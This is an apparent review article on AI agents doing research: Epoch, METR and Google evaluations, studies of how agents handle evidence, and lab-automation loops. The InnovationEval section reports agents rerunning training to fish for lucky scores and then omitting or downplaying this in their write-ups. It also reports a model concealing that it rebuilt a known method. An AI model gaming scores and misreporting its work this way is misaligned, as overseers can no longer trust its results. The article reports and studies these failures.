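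The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way, which could have lowered the scores. Africa, for example, complained in an aside that the agent's paper missed the point of the original one, something an ordinary reviewer could not have known. But many of the objections did not depend on knowing the original work, and the AI reviewers raised several of them independently. The internal reviewer, for instance, objected to the hand-picked traits and the word lists.

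Other choices could have pushed the result in either direction. Some of the core team, as they disclose, were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The team chose questions that call for originality, whereas much AI research consists of smaller, more predictable steps. The agents had six days, while the original authors had months and used far more computing time. A fairer comparison would have given researchers new to the question the same budget and deadline as the agents.

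### Inventing a training method

A numerical score makes an evaluation depend less on reviewers' tastes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test of whether an agent can invent a machine-learning technique that works as well as one from a recent paper. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours (eight graphics processors running for about 16 days) and no internet access. The agents had to develop a new method for improving a language model after its initial training on text, and the method had to beat a strong existing one.

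The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own mistakes. After an attempt, the model receives feedback, such as an error message, and computes how it would have answered with that information. Training then makes the model more likely to answer that way without the feedback. Neither agent's model had been trained on the SDPO paper.

Epoch expressed each agent's result as a share of SDPO's improvement over the existing method. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35%, but its method also made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the gain that came from the method itself, Sol's share fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying techniques that Sol already knew.

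Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both agents had reported better results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from selecting those that scored well by chance. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's write-up omitted them.

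The write-ups also described at length mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the agents had based them on. Few of the individual statements were false. A program had computed the scores, but people had to go through the submissions to establish which parts of each gain were real and which were new.

In the shadow evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol registered its hypotheses and reported a negative result, but in InnovationEval it reran training in the hope of a better result by chance and didn't disclose this. One project in each setting is too few to establish why it behaved differently. A plausible explanation is that InnovationEval gave the agent a number to raise, and it could do that most easily without doing research.

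The comparison with SDPO is demanding because SDPO is a published success. Many human projects with the same aim and budget would also have failed to match it, and most of those go unpublished. Fable 5 may also have been handicapped, because Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. However, it still came first in Prime Intellect's speedruns.

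### When the models already knew the method

By the time Epoch finished its report, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Testing these models could no longer show whether they would have invented the method, but it could still be a useful way to find out whether an agent that knows a good idea can make it work.

GPT-6 Astra scored highest of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account, although it had searched its starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative results. It then presented a different change as its main innovation, though that change contributed little to its score. Epoch also gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original paper's score, so a shortage of ideas can't fully explain the earlier failures.

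These runs also show a problem with repeating such tests. Once a paper is public, later models may learn its answer in training, so a higher score could reflect memory. The personas paper used in the shadow evaluations is now public too. Measuring progress this way requires a steady supply of unpublished work, and each new question may be easier or harder than the last.

### Designing tests and judging arguments

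In one judgement task from METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, agents designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The task is a good test of research judgement because a useful evaluation has to measure something that matters and be hard to pass by a shortcut, and an agent cannot find out whether its design is good just by running it.

*Newsroom America*, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, writes that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though both could be true if METR's bar is lower than the standard its staff apply to evaluations they would use, or if the statements refer to different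 sets of designs. METR's own phrases are the better guide to the trend and indicate real progress over a year, but they do not establish that any of the designs was good enough to use.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a similar task, a set of rated arguments called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, in its September pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Such a task tests judgement separately from engineering, since the agent writes no code and runs no experiments. But the ratings are opinions, so a model that does worse than people may reason badly, or it may apply different standards that some philosophers would accept.

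In June, METR (2026) had noticed the same contrast between engineering and judgement in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some difficult software tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

Judgement tasks are unlikely to produce a neat trend line like the one for time horizons. According to Newsroom America, Matt Putz, a contributor to the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A phrase such as "borderline above the bar" gives the direction of change but isn't precise enough to calculate a doubling time.

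### Epoch's own work

Research organisations also do plenty of work that is less ambitious than inventing a training method but still requires judgement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the Epoch Automation Reports, a set of tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Six leading models attempted the tasks in October, and Epoch graded the results by the same standards it applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric requirements.

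A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over a task, so a score of 65% doesn't mean the models can do 65% of its work. Epoch's staff would have rejected or revised everything the models submitted. The requirements that models meet may also be the easy ones. In research planning, the models suggested promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

One of Astra's mistakes would be easy to miss in a finished report. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra treated these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities, although its own settings had caused them. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style when it made a graphic, but it included so much information that the chart was hard to read, while a human designer produced a simple one.

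The average also leaves out some of the models' successes. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the average could stay well below 100% even as models take over more of the work. The list of removed tasks may then be a better measure of progress than the average.

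FrontierML, a benchmark by Synthetic Sciences, covers more questions than any of these tests. It has 25 challenges in machine-learning research. Agents have 12 hours and access to Nvidia's H100 processors to develop their own experiments and measures of success. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported on November 19 that all five models tested fell below the target. The wide range of challenges makes it less likely that one unusual question explains the result. But 12 hours is short for open-ended research, and the result doesn't show whether the agents chose the wrong experiments or ran out of time on the right ones.

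### Ideas, execution or judgement

| Test | What the agent had to decide | Basis of the result | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluations | Approach, experiments, data and conclusions | Reviews by the original authors | 2 out of 6 (Opus 4.8) |
| InnovationEval | What method to invent and how to develop it | A score, corrected after people inspected the work | 15% of the human method's gain (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
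| METR's evaluation design | What to measure and how | Ratings by METR's researchers | "Borderline above the bar" (Opus 5.5) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | How to carry out a task that staff had set | The standards for staff work | 65% of requirements (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |
| FrontierML | Experiments and measures of success | A target | Below target (all five models) |

The results can't be ranked because the tests used different models and standards. The shadow evaluations can reveal a badly chosen question or dataset that any score would miss, but two papers are too few to detect a modest improvement between models. InnovationEval can detect partial progress, but only on one problem. The Epoch tasks are closest to ordinary work, although they involve less invention.

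Weak ideas explain only some of the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol's method in InnovationEval borrowed from existing methods, and the agents in the shadow evaluations had few good ideas after their first hypotheses failed. But those first hypotheses were reasonable, and in InnovationEval even a model that had the right idea available fell short.

Execution is harder to assess because it involves two skills. Agents are now good at getting code to run, finding data and keeping experiments going for days. Getting a promising method to work is more difficult, as the attempts to rebuild SDPO show. A first version often fails because of a small bug or a bad setting, and the researcher has to decide whether to look for the fault or drop the idea. Fable 5.1 dropped SDPO after several bad results. Weaker models also gave up too early in Prime Intellect's speedruns.

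The agents' most consistent weakness across these tests was judging what a failed experiment means. In three cases, an agent treated a result that might only have reflected a poor test as a fact about the question. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals and concluded that no signal could work. Astra mistook the effect of its own settings for a fact about other models. Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO even though, if it remembered the paper, it had strong grounds to think that SDPO worked.

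This diagnosis is open to dispute, since the collaborators on the shadow evaluations disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or had simply become locked into their first conclusions. One way to find out would be to have an agent test a human researcher's hypothesis and a human researcher test the agent's, then have experts compare the results with those of an agent working alone. Giving Fable 5 the SDPO paper was a step in this direction.

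Newer models have done better where the tests allow a comparison. In February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand some of his own tasks to AI, which failed all of them. By October, models were meeting about two-thirds of the requirements on a broader set, although the tasks were not the same. Results on METR's assessment of evaluation design also improved over a year.

The shadow evaluations used the oldest models of any of these experiments, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both have stronger successors. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Until someone repeats the method with models from late 2026, the two rejections are evidence of what agents could do in the middle of that year, and the Epoch and METR results are a better guide to what agents can do now.

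## How agents treat evidence: studies of their working records

In the tests that experts judged, agents often drew large conclusions from small failed experiments, but the evidence for this comes from a handful of projects. Researchers have looked for the same weakness on a larger scale by studying agents' traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent read, thought and did.

Researchers study agents' working records because a right answer doesn't show that the agent worked it out from the data. Suppose an agent receives a file of gene measurements and must identify the gene that marks a certain type of cell. It might analyse the file, or it might remember the answer from its training or rule out the other options, then run an analysis that doesn't affect its answer. It scores full marks in every case. The difference matters when the data contain something that nobody has published, as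 researchers hope they will.

### Labelling each step of an investigation

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight domains. In four of these, the agent mainly has to carry out a known procedure correctly: simulating molecules, building model surfaces for catalysis, training a program to predict material properties and operating an atomic force microscope. In the fifth, planning a chemical synthesis, it has to search through many possible routes. In the other three, it has to infer the structure of a molecule, the ions in a solution or the layout of an electrical circuit.

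The models were GPT-4o (August 2024), GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). Sonnet 4.5 was generally the strongest, but it struggled with hidden causes. Using the same harness, it scored 60% on the easiest version of the ion task and 28% on the hardest, while GPT-4o scored 6% and 0%.

To study the reasoning, Ríos-García and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of the traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments to an answer. The model then linked related steps, such as a test and the hypothesis it addressed. A program searched the resulting diagrams for patterns, such as evidence not linked to any later step.

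| Pattern | Share of traces containing it |
|---|---|
| The agent gathers evidence and never uses it | 68% |
| The agent never revises a hypothesis | 71% |
| The agent states a hypothesis and never tests it | 53% |
| The agent revises a hypothesis after evidence against it | 26% |
| The agent tests one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

In one trace, Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule from a spectrum that shows how many hydrogen atoms occupy each kind of position. It proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed six hydrogens at a position where the measured spectrum showed three, and the agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester". It then blamed the mismatch on errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer.

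The 68% figure is the share of traces with at least one unused result, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. The labelling rules also counted every tool output as evidence, including lists of files. A careful chemist would probably leave a result unused too. The rate was highest (81%) for Sonnet 4.5, the most successful model, and lowest (35%) for GPT-OSS-120B, so it may partly reflect how much evidence an agent collects.

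Some traces contain no evidence against the agent's hypothesis, and an agent that guesses right at the start has nothing to revise, so the 26% doesn't measure how often agents change their minds when they are wrong. A more direct sign of trouble is that in 23% of Sonnet 4.5's traces and 24% of GPT-4o's, evidence contradicted a hypothesis and the agent neither revised it nor proposed an alternative.

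The labels are only moderately trustworthy. Experts agreed with 95.7% of them in a check of 25 traces, but they were reviewing labels the model had already assigned, which is an easier test than labelling the traces from scratch. The paper's appendix also gives two conflicting sets of figures for individual models. In a table, the rate of revision after refutation is 41% of Sonnet 4.5's traces, but in the accompanying text it is 4%. The table fits the overall average much better.

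Ríos-García and colleagues also started new runs with steps copied from earlier ones to test whether a good start would help. In the machine-learning tasks, one or two steps from a successful run improved the results. In the molecule, ion and synthesis tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly all of a successful run. Starting from nearly all of a failed run cut success on the molecule and ion tasks to 12% or less. This is a practical concern for long loops, because a harness that preserves an agent's full history keeps its mistakes too.

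### What the variance split can and cannot show

This is the study that IdeaHorizon cited for attributing 41.4% of the variation in outcomes to the model and 1.5% to the harness. To get these figures, Ríos-García and colleagues first measured each model's knowledge and reasoning in every domain with separate sets of questions. They then fitted a formula for the probability *p* that a run succeeds. In simplified form:

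ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bK* + *cR* + harness + tool descriptions + task.

*K* and *R* are the model's knowledge and reasoning scores, and the weights *b* and *c* vary with the domain and the difficulty. Reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the explained variance, and adding knowledge brings the model's total to 45.2%. Across eight versions of the formula, the model's share ranged from 31% to 46%, while the harness and two minor factors together stayed below 4%. For these models, harnesses and tasks, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of harness.

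The split would change with a different selection of models and harnesses. The models were up to 13 months apart in age and differed greatly in ability, while the two harnesses were nearly the same. Both ran a simple loop without a separate reviewer or a search over alternatives, and they differed mainly in how the model wrote its tool requests. Three similar models in two very different harnesses could easily produce the opposite result.

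The formula also has no term for how well a model suits a harness. In the surface-building task, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0% in one harness and 100% in the other, while Sonnet 4.5 scored 100% in both. Formatting errors may explain much of this difference, since 41% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces contained malformed responses. In the SciWorkBench comparison, which accounted for the pairing of model and harness, the pairing mattered about as much as the model.

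Finally, the split concerns task completion, not how agents treated evidence, so it gives little support to the paper's conclusion that work on harnesses can't repair the reasoning. Ríos-García and colleagues did not test any harness designed to repair reasoning, such as Takahara and Mizoguchi's register of hypotheses or *EvoSCM* (2026), in which agents revise an executable causal model.

### Removing and reversing the evidence

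*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) gives a short proof that even a perfectly labelled trace can't show whether an answer depended on the data. Two agents could run the same commands, write the same notes and reach the same answer on one dataset, yet respond differently if the data changed. An evaluator who has only the original run can't tell them apart, so Zhang and Li changed the data.

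They used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published studies of gene activity in individual cells. For each question, a simple statistic determines which answer the data support. One question asks which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells, and in the original file it is highest for PECAM1. Zhang and Li made three altered versions:

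- **Harmless edit:** they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the donors. The data still support PECAM1.
- **Evidence removed:** they deleted PECAM1 from the file, so the data no longer settle the question.
- **Evidence reversed:** they swapped the values for PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so the data now support PAX7.

Six agents attempted this question, in 16 runs per version. All 16 runs answered PECAM1 on the original file and after the harmless edit. With PECAM1 deleted, all 16 still chose it, and only the three Claude Haiku 4.5 runs reported that the question could not be answered from the data. Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the gene was missing and chose it as "the only option left". After the swap, five runs answered PAX7, which the data now supported, and 11 still answered PECAM1. The benchmark scores against the original answer, so it gave those 11 runs full marks and the other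 five zero.

Across all 18 questions, 98% of the Claude agents' answers did not change after the harmless edits, the same rate as when the agents were rerun without edits. When the decisive evidence was missing, the agents reported in 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, but in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. When the evidence contradicted the original answer, the agents followed the evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

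Zhang and Li combine these results into a measure called evidence-grounded accuracy. A run counts only if the agent answers correctly on the original data, changes its answer or reports a problem when the evidence is missing, and follows the reversed evidence. The Claude agents averaged 95% on ordinary accuracy and 41% on this measure.

| Model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
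|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |

Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate model but scored highest on evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from changing its answer without reporting that evidence was missing. Under a stricter rule that requires agents to report missing evidence, every agent scored between 17% and 28%. The ranking is uncertain because there were only 18 questions.

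The agents could analyse the data well enough. Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes. Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, but with data it stayed above 90%. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. Hiding the names also removes other clues, but the most likely explanation is that the agents had been relying on memory over the data.

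The question format made the problem worse. When Zhang and Li added an option to answer that the data were insufficient, agents chose it in 57% of the runs with missing evidence and never chose it in runs with the original data.

Some answers that count as failures are also sensible. The tendon question asks which marker researchers used, and the answer is PECAM1 whatever the file contains. A biologist who found PECAM1's usual pattern under the name PAX7 might well suspect that the labels had been swapped, as Zhang and Li had in fact done. Sonnet 5 reasoned this way on another question, where a gene typical of one kind of light-sensitive cell appeared most active in another.

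Zhang and Li reply that in most runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed only 67% of the reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of different cells. Failing to mention the conflict is harder to defend than the choice of answer, because a researcher can check a suspected labelling error if the agent reports it. Otherwise, the next step of the loop builds on the answer.

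### Measuring heat with a faulty simulator

Zhang and Li's tests gave agents fixed data. Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory published *SciResearch-Eval* in November. It lets agents design their own experiments but gives them a simulator that might be wrong. The agent must measure the thermal properties of a flat sample. It starts with data from one experiment, in which a heater warms the front of the sample while the back cools in air. It can run four more experiments, choosing the heating power, duration and thermometer positions. It then adjusts the properties in the simulator until the simulated temperatures match the measured ones.

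For each of three properties, the agent reports an estimate and a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. The "real" sample is a more detailed simulation, so Weston and colleagues know the true values exactly. In 38 of the 93 tasks, the sample includes physics that the agent's simulator lacks: a glued joint, radiation from the front, heat escaping through the sides or a conductivity that changes with temperature.

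In one practice task, the sample conducts heat better as it warms up, but the simulator assumes constant conductivity. The agent has to report the conductivity at room temperature, which is 0.70 watts per metre per kelvin. Opus 5.5 ran only experiments that heated the sample strongly, and reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75 that excluded the true value. GPT-6 Astra also heated the sample gently, so that its conductivity barely changed, and reported 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72. Opus 5.5 already had the data it needed, because extending the trend in its own two results back to no heating gives 0.71.

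The table gives results for the 38 tasks with missing physics, at each model's default settings. An agent that judged its uncertainty correctly would give a range that contains the true value about 95% of the time.

| Model | True value within the range | Named the missing physics | Tried much gentler heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 89% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 66% | 70% |
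| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 14% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 3% | 17% |
| Three open-weight models | 20–38% | 0–14% | 3–31% |

Only Fable 5.2 and Astra reliably handled the physics missing from the simulator. Their estimates were far closer to the truth than Opus 5.5's, and their ranges were no wider, so greater caution alone doesn't explain the difference. Every model did well on control tasks, where nothing was wrong with the simulator.

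Agents that named the problem did not always correct for it. When Opus 5.5 named the missing physics, its ranges still missed the true value 23% of the time. Astra's ranges missed it 18% of the time even when Astra had not named the cause. Astra usually looked for conditions in which the simulator fitted the data well, and based its answer only on the experiment run under those conditions. Opus 5.5 more often pooled data that the simulator could not explain.

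An ordinary test might have missed all this. The agents also had to predict the result of an experiment they could not run, and every current Claude model succeeded each time, even when the properties it had fitted were wrong. A faulty simulator can predict temperatures well because errors in the fitted properties compensate for the missing physics.

Advice did little to help the models' ranges include the true value. Weston and colleagues told the Claude 5.5 models that their ranges assumed a correct simulator and should be wider, but this had no effect. Describing Astra's strategy to Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 cut their typical error by more than half, but they also narrowed their ranges, so the ranges missed the true value almost as often as before. More reasoning worked much better. At its second-highest reasoning setting, Opus 5.5 gave ranges that included the true value 97% of the time,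 though it wrote about 13 times as much text as at its default. The older and open-weight models gained little or nothing from higher settings.

### Whether newer models are closing the gap

On the heat task, Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model in the 25,000-run study, gave a range that included the true value 39% of the time, compared with 99% for Fable 5.2 about a year later. In the AI newsletter *Import AI 482*, Clark interprets this as a sign that the most powerful models are becoming appropriately sceptical of their equipment. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Fable, but the numbers support his interpretation for the heat task.

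*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), published in October, also reports progress. It tests whether models follow Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. Models that answered without first reasoning broke the rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the new probabilities exactly and remained consistent over ten or more pieces of data, which might make harnesses that force belief updates unnecessary. But an agent that updates correctly when tested may still not notice, during a long project, that a result calls for an update.

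The altered-evidence results are less encouraging. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 followed reversed evidence less often than the older Haiku 4.5. Haiku is also a smaller model, so the difference may depend more on how much a model remembers than on its age. If so, the problem could grow as models learn more. Zhang and Li did not test Fable 5.2 or Astra, the two models that did best on the heat task.

Success on one kind of task may not carry over to others. Astra coped well with a faulty simulator but misread the effect of its own settings in Epoch's tests. In the heat task, a poor fit between the simulator and the data gives the agent a clue that something is wrong, but many research mistakes leave no such clue.

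### The comparison with human scientists

Human scientists also keep hypotheses that the data contradict, and sometimes they are right to. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the nineteenth century, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity, proposed an unseen planet and found Neptune. They explained Mercury's deviations the same way, but the planet they looked for did not exist. Neither decision was obviously better at the time, so requiring agents to drop a hypothesis whenever data contradict it would be a poor standard.

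None of these three studies gave people the tasks it gave agents, so they can't show that agents treat evidence worse than scientists do. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that peer review, replication and concern for reputation constrain human scientists but not agents. This argument is only partly convincing, because people can also review and replicate an agent's work.

Using other models as reviewers is less reassuring. Zhang and Li had Opus 5.5 grade runs in which the evidence had been reversed, and gave it the original answer as a reference. Nearly nine times out of ten, it scored runs that ignored the reversed evidence above runs that followed it. When they told it to mark down answers that the agent's analysis did not support, it scored the runs that followed the evidence higher about 83% of the time. A model reviewing new research would have no reference answer to mislead it, but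 it could share the agent's expectations.

Agents differ from people more in sharing expectations with each other than in being stubborn. Stubborn scientists often hold different hypotheses, and they have good reason to look for flaws in each other's work. On the tendon question, all nine runs of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol stayed with PECAM1 after the swap, so using one of these models to check another would not have been an independent test.

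## Loops that run physical experiments

A laboratory measurement doesn't depend on what a language model expects to find, so it can provide the independent check that a second model often can't. But taking a measurement is much slower than running a program, and even an accurate one can mislead. The review *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (August 2026) describes feedback from biomedical experiments as sparse, delayed and noisy.

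### Few rounds and noisy readings

Autoresearch could run 2,880 five-minute experiments in the ten days that researchers at Google needed for one round of tests on DNA molecules, which they chose partly because the tests are unusually quick. A round of protein tests takes three to six weeks. A laboratory can compensate by testing many candidates at once, and Google tested about 1,000 per round, but an agent that works for three rounds can still change its approach only twice.

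Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, point out that a loop can waste effort by spending many rounds on experiments of little value, or by making every round expensive. Noise makes this worse, because a researcher has to choose between testing new candidates and repeating old tests. Suppose that

reading = true value + *b* + random error,

where *b* is a bias that affects every test in the same way. Averaging *n* readings divides the typical random error by √*n*, so halving it takes four times as many tests. With money for 1,000 tests, a researcher can try 1,000 molecules once each or 250 molecules four times each.

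Repeating a test does not reduce *b*. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination and gradual drift among the common problems of biological experiments, and either can shift every reading in a batch. Researchers look for such errors with controls, which are tests on samples whose correct result they already know. For example, a binding test on a tube with no target protein should find no binding.

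According to *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, a closed loop in biomedicine needs AI that can reason about a question for days to months, access to laboratories and clinics as well as computational checks, and methods for learning from poor feedback. Scientists would choose the experiments, and the AI would record which hypothesis each result tests. The review describes the full loop as "still often anecdotal". The only externally checked loop in the survey by Ding and colleagues was CAMEO, a materials system from 2020.

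### A digital copy of the workbench

On October 16, 2026, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* presented two projects. In one, agents control a pipetting robot, and in the other, they design molecules that people test. The robot has so far handled only food colouring and water, although some news coverage, such as *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来* (张, 2026) in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a single robotic loop.

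Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, describe the robot's software, VERID. It keeps a digital copy of the workbench, including the position of each plate, the contents of each well and the number of unused pipette tips. A cycle runs as follows:

1. The agent looks up the current state of the bench and writes a block of commands, such as a series of dilutions.
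2. VERID duplicates the digital bench and runs the commands on the duplicate, skipping the waiting times. It rejects commands that would draw from an empty well, overflow a full one, pipette into a plate with its lid on or cause a collision.
3. If the commands pass, the robot carries them out. VERID updates the digital copy and stores video, instrument data and a log of every action.
4. The agent reads the measurements and decides what to do next.

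Other laboratories use similar safeguards. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes AEGIS, which checks a pipetting protocol with a database of rules and a language model, then monitors the pipettes during the run.

VERID's simulation mainly tracks quantities, such as how much liquid a well holds. It doesn't model how well the liquid has mixed, so commands can pass the check and still produce wrong data. In one test, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough, and the simulation rejected the move because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. The agent mixed the dye with seven tips instead, and the eighth channel later appeared to deliver 28–47% less dye than the others.

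The agent's controls traced the apparent fault in the eighth channel to mixing, its workaround for the first problem. Mixing had left a film of dye inside the other seven tips, which added about 41% to what they delivered, while the dry eighth tip had delivered the right amount. The agent first tested eight dry tips, and all the channels delivered the same amount. It then mixed the dye with tips 2 to 8 and kept the first one dry, and the shortfall moved to channel 1.

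In another test, the agent was supposed to halve the concentration of a dye at each step, but the measured reduction was only 1.4- to 1.8-fold. The agent suspected poor mixing, which was partly right, but the human operator found the cause by watching a video taken from the side. Dense dye was settling at the bottom of the wells, and some pipette tips were pressed against the well floor. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and changed the mixing, each step gave a 1.92- to 1.99-fold reduction.

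More rounds of feedback don't always help. Delley and colleagues also asked agents to work out the composition of four dye mixtures from camera images. Lower scores were better, and zero was perfect. One agent's score worsened from 247 to 307 over four rounds because it kept adding concentrated dye that overloaded the camera. It worked out the problem from inconsistencies in its data and wrote notes for its successor, which scored 58 on a new set of mixtures. An agent limited to one round did slightly worse on the second set than its predecessor had on the first (162 against 142), so the second set probably wasn't easier. Each condition was run only once, though, so luck could account for some of the improvement.

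### The myoglobin designs that stuck to everything

The second project was a search for aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold into shapes that bind to a protein. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on Google's Gemini models to design aptamers for two human proteins. Thrombin helps blood clot and already has several good aptamers. Myoglobin stores oxygen in muscle and has no natural groove for DNA to fit into.

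In each round, a company made the DNA strands, and researchers mixed them with magnetic beads coated in the protein. They washed away any that hadn't bound and sequenced the rest. A strand that was more common afterwards had apparently bound to the protein. Each candidate cost about $3.

A strand can also become more common by sticking to the bead. The researchers therefore ran the same test on bare beads and on beads coated with other proteins. They also included 53 random strands, none of which passed as binders. These controls completely changed the picture for myoglobin:

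| Myoglobin result | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strands at least twice as common after the test, before correction | 6.5% | 12.4% | 29.9% |
| New designs that bound, after correction for bare beads | 10.2% | 3.7% | 33.5% |
| Binders specific to the intended protein | 75.0% | 19.1% | 72.4% |

Most of the strands that bound to myoglobin did so nonspecifically. Without the controls, the second round looked almost twice as good as the first. Around 60% of the designs in the first two rounds were G-quadruplexes, compact four-stranded folds that are common among published aptamers. G-quadruplexes that the agents had designed for thrombin bound to myoglobin about twice as often as the designs meant for myoglobin did.

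An analyst agent worked this out from the raw counts without a hint from the researchers. The agents then began subtracting bare-bead binding before judging a design, limited plain G-quadruplexes to 15% of the myoglobin designs, and moved most of the pool to other shapes. In the third round, 184 of 549 new designs bound, and 180 of those had the other shapes.

The analyst agent also claimed that Boltz-2, a popular structure-prediction program, was making the problem worse by giving high confidence scores to sticky molecules. The agents tested this by including 25 high-scoring designs in the next round, and none bound. Cutts and colleagues later tried 12 computational scores on the third-round pool, and ten did little or no better than guessing. The other two measure how cleanly a strand folds and don't account for the protein, so they couldn't have replaced the experiment.

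Computational design works better for proteins, but many designs still fail when tested in the laboratory. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported in August 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 had designed proteins that bound to 14 of 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked.

A loop that learns from uncorrected data can get steadily worse. Cutts and colleagues found that a program trained on early results, before the bare-bead correction, treated stretches of guanine as a sign of a good binder, and its predictions for later pools were backwards. People make similar mistakes. The peer reviewers of *In silico design and validation of high-affinity RNA aptamers for SARS-CoV-2* had to ask for a control with a non-target protein to check whether the aptamers were sticking to proteins in general.

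The thrombin results are also an encouraging sign of agents' judgement. None of the 167 designs bound in the first round. The agents traced this to interference from the fixed sequences at both ends of every strand, which the laboratory needs to copy the DNA. After they allowed for this, 26.0% of new designs bound in the second round and 42.1% in the third. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, an agent treated a few failed tests as proof that no solution existed.

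### How good the molecules are, and what people did

The evidence that the myoglobin aptamers work is weaker than the jump to 33.5% suggests, because the eight aptamers that Cutts and colleagues retested one at a time were all for thrombin. Six bound. The four strongest were improved versions of known aptamers and reached half their maximum binding at roughly 25 to 133 nanomolar (lower means stronger binding). The entirely new designs needed more than 1,000 nanomolar, if they bound at all. Google Research's announcement mentions single-digit nanomolar binders for cancer targets, a stronger result than any of these.

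The best myoglobin strand became about 12 times more common during the test, but two thrombin strands that became about five and ten times more common barely bound when tested alone. Many of the myoglobin hits may therefore bind weakly, though the comparison is only suggestive because the proteins are different. The four published myoglobin aptamers that the team included as positive controls didn't bind, so the team had no known binder to confirm that the myoglobin test worked.

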